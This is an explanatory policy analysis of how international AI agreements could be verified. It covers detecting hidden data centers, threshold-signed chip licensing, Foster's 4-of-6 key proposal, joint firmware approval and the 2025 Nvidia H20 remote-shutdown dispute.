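The staff of a secret project are harder to disguise than its equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence as three separate sources of evidence. It notes that whistleblower programs are ready to use without new technology, but that the effectiveness of all three sources is unclear. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If each person had a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, a project with 200 staff would have an 87 percent chance of being exposed within the year, and a project with 20 would have an 18 percent chance. A state that chose its staff carefully and threatened their families could make exposure much less likely in both cases.

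Inspectors could interview engineers at declared sites rather than wait for someone to volunteer information. They could ask where former colleagues now work and look for conflicting answers, though a well-prepared witness can lie. Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit sources and break into networks without the Prover's permission, but other countries may not believe their findings.

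A tip or a suspicious photograph only gives the Verifier a place to look. To confirm it, the Verifier needs a challenge inspection before anyone can move the servers. The Prover might refuse. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that an agreement could treat the refusal itself as a violation, so the Verifier would not have to prove what was inside.

The Prover could respond by using many small sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that groups of about 5,000 chips could carry out a large training run together over ordinary networks. Twenty such groups would match the 100,000-chip cluster, and each would look like a factory. But every extra site gives the Verifier another chance to find one. If each site had a 10 percent chance of being discovered, the Verifier would have an 88 percent chance of finding at least one of the twenty, but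 if each had a 1 percent chance, it would probably find none.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips and their supply chain first, with the search for data centers as a backup. Advanced chips come from few factories, while a data center can be almost any building with enough power. Concentrating the chips in fewer countries, for example through export controls, would reduce the number of governments that have to cooperate.

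The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes further and would move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared, monitored facilities. Somebody would still have to find a hidden site, but the Verifier would not need to know what it was computing. Finding 17 networked H100s at an undeclared site would be enough to establish a violation.

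## Who controls the licensing system

A complete registry would show the Verifier which chips exist, but someone must still decide which ones to license, and that party can stop the rest from running. Harack and colleagues describe three arrangements: the Prover runs the licensing system while the Verifier watches, the Verifier runs it, or several parties share control. The choice affects how much the Verifier has to check, and it matters even more if the agreement breaks down.

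### A Prover that licenses its own chips

The Verifier has the most to check when the Prover issues the licenses. It needs the key ceremony, the numbered signatures, the log and a monitored perimeter around the signing machines. The staff work for the Prover, so the Verifier should assume they would sign whatever their government ordered.

If the Prover controls the licensing system, it gives up very little, because it can keep licensing its own chips if it leaves the agreement. Harack and colleagues consider such an agreement less robust to shocks unless it includes another means of enforcement, such as sanctions or the Verifier's return to unrestricted training.

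The signing machines would also be an attractive target. An enemy that destroyed them and their backups could stop the Prover's chips once their allowances ran out, without attacking a data center. Harack and colleagues suggest hiding the machines' location, which seems incompatible with monitoring them. As a possible solution, both sides could inspect the equipment at a shared facility and seal it in a shipping container with sensors. The Prover would then take the container wherever it likes and relay the sensor data through its own network to conceal the location. If contact failed for longer than an agreed time, the Prover would have to bring the container back for inspection.

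Harack and colleagues call this highly speculative. But they designed the container for military AI chips. A signing module needs far less power and cooling, so it would be easier to hide.

### A Verifier that licenses its rival's chips

A Verifier that signs the licenses has its own record of them and doesn't need to inspect the Prover's issuing system. But it must guard its signing key, and it still needs the same evidence about locks and unlisted chips.

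If the Prover leaves, the Verifier stops signing licenses and the chips halt when their allowances run out. How long they stay halted depends on the lock, and a simple pod lock would probably fail first.

The Verifier could also stop signing licenses even if the Prover was obeying every rule, perhaps to gain an advantage in a trade dispute. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares requiring a counterparty's continuing approval to "distributing a veto". The treaty could list the permitted reasons for refusing a license, but the chips would still stop if the Verifier ignored the list.

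Two rivals might accept this if each licensed the other's chips. Harack and colleagues compare the arrangement to nuclear deterrence, in which both sides are deliberately vulnerable. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third part of the flexHEG series, proposes a similar mutual veto that states would probably not use regularly. The veto's main value would be the leverage it gave the state that was behind in AI to press the leader to slow down or share its technology.

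The two sides would not be equally vulnerable. In a mutual shutdown, a state with ten times as much computing power as its rival would lose ten times as much. If a state had secretly learned to bypass the locks on its own chips, it would lose almost nothing, and it could refuse to license its rival's chips while its own kept running.

If the Verifier put the signing machines in the Prover's country, the Prover could seize them or turn away the people and equipment needed to maintain them. Harack and colleagues point out that even an embassy is safe only as long as the host state chooses not to use force. A good signing module would erase its key if someone broke in, so the Prover could not use the key, but the chips would then need another license issuer. Machines in the Verifier's country would be safer from seizure, but the Prover would depend on a foreign supplier for every license renewal.

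### Splitting the power to sign

When several parties share control, they usually need a voting rule. In threshold signing, any *t* of *n* key holders can together issue a license. A 3-of-5 rule, for example, requires signatures from three of the five key holders.

One way to build this is to give each holder an ordinary signing key and store all the public keys in the chip. The chip accepts a license once it has counted *t* valid signatures. Petrie and Aarne give a short program that does this for firmware updates. It ignores signatures from anyone not on the list and counts each signer only once, so one holder cannot reach *t* by signing repeatedly.

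The alternative is for the holders to share a single private key without any of them having all of it. The underlying idea, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, relies on simple geometry. Two points determine a straight line, and three points with different horizontal positions determine a parabola, if a straight line counts as a special case. To require three holders out of five, a computer draws a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number, then gives each holder a different point on the curve. Any three holders can work out the curve and find the secret. Two holders learn nothing, because their points fit a curve through every possible secret. (Real systems do this with whole numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock.)

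In threshold signing, each holder uses its own share of the key to make a partial signature, and any three partial signatures combine into one ordinary signature. The holders never need to reassemble the key. If they reassembled it on one machine, whoever controlled that machine could copy it and sign alone from then on.

A chip that checks one combined signature needs to store only one public key, which suits designs with thousands of tiny locks. Separate signatures take more space, but they let the Verifier see who approved each license.

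### Three of five or five of five

With either method, two numbers describe how the rule can fail:

**Holders needed to forge a license = t**

**Holders needed to block a license = n − t + 1**

If *n* − *t* + 1 holders refuse, only *t* − 1 are left, one fewer than a license requires. The number of holders needed to forge a license (*t*) and the number needed to block one (*n* − *t* + 1) always add up to *n* + 1. For a given number of holders, making licenses harder to forge therefore makes them easier to block.

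The table assumes that over the life of an agreement each key has a 5 percent chance of being stolen and a 5 percent chance of being destroyed, independently of the others.

| Rule | Keys a forger needs | Lost keys that stop all licensing | Chance of forgery | Chance of a permanent stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 23 percent | 1 in 3.2 million |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.12 percent | 0.12 percent |
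| 4 of 6 | 4 | 3 | 0.009 percent | 0.22 percent |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 in 3.2 million | 23 percent |

A 5-of-5 rule, which requires all five key holders to approve each license, gives every holder proof that no license exists without its consent. But any holder can stop all the chips, and so can anyone who destroys one key or coerces one holder. Harack and colleagues use the same example of five keys in five places to show that each place becomes a security liability for the Prover. A 3-of-5 rule survives the loss of two keys, but it lets any three holders issue licenses without the other two knowing. Backup copies of the keys would make a permanent shutdown less likely but would make it easier to steal a key.

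Real keys are less independent than assumed in the table. If all five holders use the same model of security module, one flaw could expose every key. If three of the five holders belong to the same alliance, a 3-of-5 rule gives that alliance complete control. The Verifier should therefore count the separate governments and types of equipment an attacker would have to overcome, rather than just the keys.

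### Why the power to see is also the power to stop

If signing a license takes *t* of the *n* keys, the Verifier and its allies can be certain that no license exists without their knowledge only if they hold at least *n* − *t* + 1 keys. The other holders then have too few keys to sign a license on their own. This is also the minimum number of keys needed to block every license.

No choice of *t* and *n* gives the Verifier assurance while keeping the Prover independent. If the Prover and its allies hold at least *t* keys, they can license chips in secret, and can keep doing so after the Prover leaves the agreement. If they hold fewer, the other holders can shut the Prover's chips down.

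Dividing the keys carefully can still prevent some abuses. Under a 4-of-5 rule, the Prover and the Verifier might hold two keys each and a neutral party one. Neither the Prover nor the Verifier could then issue a license without the other, even with the neutral party's help. Either could block licenses, as under a 5-of-5 rule, but the system would still work if any one key were lost.

The parties could instead give a blocking share to neutral states. The Verifier would then depend on those states to report every license they signed, and a small state may struggle to resist pressure from a large one. Several neutral states would be harder to coerce than one.

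Some flexHEG proposals instead let any one of several major states issue a license. An owner's chips would stop only if all of those states refused, which protects the owner from a single hostile government. The rule could still work against smugglers or terrorists whom every state wanted to stop. When the Verifier and the Prover are rivals, the rule is useless to the Verifier if the Prover or a close ally can issue licenses.

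Shared control can also help when chips go missing. A holder can prove it signed a license by producing the signature, but to prove it did not sign one, it would probably need evidence from every device containing its key. If *n* − *t* + 1 holders could provide this evidence for a missing chip, the chip could not have a valid license. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that verifiably refusing licenses to missing chips could restore confidence after a genuine loss.

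Longer licenses make the conflict less severe. A Prover with 30 days of allowance has 30 days to negotiate after a refusal, but it could also use that time for a breakout. Another compromise is to put only some of the chips under foreign control. Harack and colleagues suggest that rivals could gradually move more of their computing power to neutral territory, each matching the other's steps. The rivals could increase the share of chips under joint licensing in the same way.

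### Whether locks make an agreement more stable

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that an agreement a state can leave overnight may be more stable than one whose chips enforce the rules automatically. If each state controls its own chips and one resumes forbidden training, the other can do the same as soon as it finds out, so leaving first brings little advantage. Under automatic enforcement, a state might spend years secretly preparing to bypass its locks, then leave the agreement while its rival's chips are still locked.

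This argument favors Prover-run licensing if the Verifier detects cheating quickly and verification alone is enough to contain the danger. It would fail if a state could gain a decisive advantage before anyone noticed. According to the paper, almost immediate checks would leave a state only hours to do this, which does not seem plausible at present.

The paper supports its case with a simple model of a race between two states. Suppose a state values victory 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power, and has a 75 percent chance of winning if it leaves first. According to the paper, a 10 percent chance that the race would end in catastrophe could be enough to keep it in the agreement. If defeat and catastrophe both have a value of zero, and staying has a value of 1, then leaving is worth:

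**0.75 × 0.90 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01**

On these assumptions, the state would be almost indifferent, and any further loss from catastrophe would tip it toward staying in the agreement. If it valued victory twice as much as the status quo, it would prefer to stay only when the chance of catastrophe exceeded 33 percent. An agreement could therefore be stable in this model, but that depends heavily on how much leaders want to win.

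Even under binding rules, a state that can make its own chips could gradually leave the licensing system by producing chips without locks, though this would give other states time to react. The paper suggests the parties might spread the supply chain across several countries so that none could make advanced chips alone.

### Bill Foster's six countries

Foster, the member of Congress who said Nvidia had privately called chip tracking feasible, has proposed international licensing for AI chips. He said in a May 2025 talk, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, that owners should have to periodically renew permission to run their chips. The main purpose would be to disable smuggled chips and keep advanced AI away from China, Russia and Iran.

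The licenses would come from the six or eight democracies that control essential steps in chip production. In Foster's example, six countries each hold a key and any four can issue a license. He did not want the US president to decide alone who could run AI chips. He also wanted the system to survive if one of the governments became untrustworthy, or if Taiwan's government ceased to exist after a war. Under a 4-of-6 rule, the system would still work with two keys missing, and no single country could grant or refuse a license, though any three could block one.

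Foster suggested that a license might last six months. At each startup, the chip would check the license against a trusted timer in its module and would not run if the license had expired. In six months, 10,000 H100s could perform about 6 × 10^25 operations, which might be acceptable if a smuggler held the chips but is a lot if a rival state did. If the chip checked only at startup, an owner could keep using it after the license expired by not restarting it.

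Foster acknowledged that the scheme depends on secure boot. He had found references in Nvidia's public documents to a debug mode that appeared to bypass it, and said that exported chips must not have such a mode.

Foster also saw renewals as a way to make companies report what they were doing with large numbers of chips. If a company stopped reporting, the licensing countries could raise the matter at the next renewal. He hoped that international meetings on AI safety would then have the definite task of deciding the conditions for a license. He said in the talk that the Chip Security Act would require only a study of licensing.

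Foster's plan would protect the democracies from one another, but it would not by itself verify an agreement with China. If China were the Prover, foreign countries would hold all the keys, much as in a system run by the Verifier. If China were the Verifier, it would have no key that would let it make sure the six countries were not secretly licensing their own chips. It would need a blocking share, which the plan is meant to deny it.

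### Changing the rules together

The parties may later need to fix software flaws, lower the cap or replace a key holder. Anyone who can make such changes alone could also remove the license check. The flexHEG reports therefore propose joint approval for changes to the firmware and the rules it enforces.

In the basic design, the manufacturer puts the public keys of several major states or blocs, called approvers, into each guarantee processor during assembly. A new version of the rules needs every approver's signature. The chip locks if its version of the rules expires, but a smaller group of approvers, such as a majority, can extend the current version.

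Letting approvers extend the current rules prevents one approver from shutting down the world's chips by refusing to sign an update. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* shows that extensions create other problems. With three approvers and a majority rule, two could refuse an extension until the third met their demands. If a single approver could grant extensions, it might sign stricter rules in public and then secretly extend the old ones for its own data centers. The chips there could not detect that newer rules existed.

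Signed firmware reports would expose this on declared chips, but not on chips that the approver claimed had been lost in transit. The paper therefore suggests keeping each approver's key in a device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign conflicting versions. The paper leaves the details to future research.

If approval must be unanimous, the approver least worried about a risk can prevent everyone else from restricting it. A supermajority could act sooner, but could also pass rules aimed at one country's chips. The paper predicts that major states will demand enough votes to block new rules, and gives that number as *n* − *k*, where *n* is the total number of votes and *k* is the number required to pass a rule. The correct number is *n* − *k* + 1, because if a rule needs three votes out of five, two refusals still leave three votes in favor.

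The number of signatures required can depend on the change. Petrie and Aarne suggest that adjusting a setting within a fixed range could need fewer signatures than replacing the whole system. Each license could specify the oldest firmware version that may use it, to prevent owners from ignoring an update.

Some designs outside AI also require several parties to sign an update. *Strong Federations* (2016), a design for blockchains that several organizations run together, requires a supermajority of the operators to sign each software update because any single signer could be "compromised or coerced to comply". *Protecting the Integrity of IoT Sensor Data and Firmware* (2022) applies threshold signatures to the firmware of networked meters and shows how the group of signers can change. Each meter permanently stores the first group's public key. When the membership changes, the old group signs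 the new group's key, and the meter follows this chain of signatures to the current group.

An AI chip that used such a chain would also have to store the newest key it had accepted. Otherwise, enough former members could use their old shares to sign a different successor, and the chip could not identify the right chain.

### The dispute over remote shutdown

In July 2025 the US government allowed Nvidia to resume sales to China of the H20, a chip designed to comply with American export controls. About two weeks later, on July 31, China's internet regulator summoned the company. The regulator said that American AI experts had revealed tracking and remote shutdown technology in Nvidia's chips, according to the report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025). *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (Xinhua, 2025)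 reports that the regulator demanded an explanation and supporting documents, and that US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips.

In a statement carried by CTV News, Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor, a hidden way to access or control them. Nobody appears to have published proof that the H20 can be shut down remotely. But Nvidia could not easily prove that it can't be, because a full inspection destroys the chip.

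Nvidia set out its wider objections a few days later in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The post was by David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). Reber argued that a built-in kill switch would be a "gift to hackers" and a permanent flaw beyond the owner's control. He compared it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Nvidia's products are used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, where a sudden shutdown could be dangerous.

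Reber's historical example was the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while keeping a way to read them. Researchers soon found serious flaws, and the public did not trust it. The government had split each chip's decryption key between two of its own agencies, so that neither could use it alone, and had kept the encryption method secret. The case is a good argument against secret designs and against dividing a key among offices that answer to the same leader. It is weaker evidence against a license lock, which does not need to give anyone access to the owner's data.

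The flexHEG reports propose opening the entire design to inspection to address the charge of hidden access. Every party would know that the lock exists, what it checks and who can sign a license. Buyers would still need evidence that the factory followed the published design.

The other reply is that a lapsing license needs no remote stop command, which an owner could block anyway, as Petrie and colleagues point out. A hacker who stole the license-signing keys could keep chips running but could not switch them off with those keys. To stop the chips, an attacker would have to prevent renewals until the allowances ran out, for example by destroying enough keys. Owners would normally have hours or days to respond, and threshold signing would let licensing continue if only a few keys were lost.

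These replies don't remove the central objection. Petrie and colleagues themselves write that a license required for general use is "effectively a remote off-switch". An owner who knows how the switch works still depends on whoever issues the licenses. A flaw in the licensing mechanism could also stop chips by mistake, whatever the key holders intend.

The parties could reduce the harm by limiting the lock to specialized AI chips in data centers. Petrie and colleagues would always allow certain safe actions, which could include any work on small groups of chips, or approved work such as running a particular model. A hospital could then keep using an AI service even if its country lost the right to train new models. But permanent permission would be hard to withdraw, so an error in it could leave a lasting loophole.

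Nvidia's position on tracking has shifted since its 2025 post, which supported monitoring software used with the customer's knowledge and consent. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* reports that Fleet Intelligence is now compulsory for some foreign customers. This does not mean that Nvidia has accepted license locks.

Ansari calls remote disablement politically speculative because it threatens national sovereignty. The H20 dispute supports that judgment, since China summoned Nvidia over an off switch that the company said did not exist. If an American issuer controlled the licenses, the switch would be real and documented, and China would probably refuse to accept it without gaining similar power over American chips.
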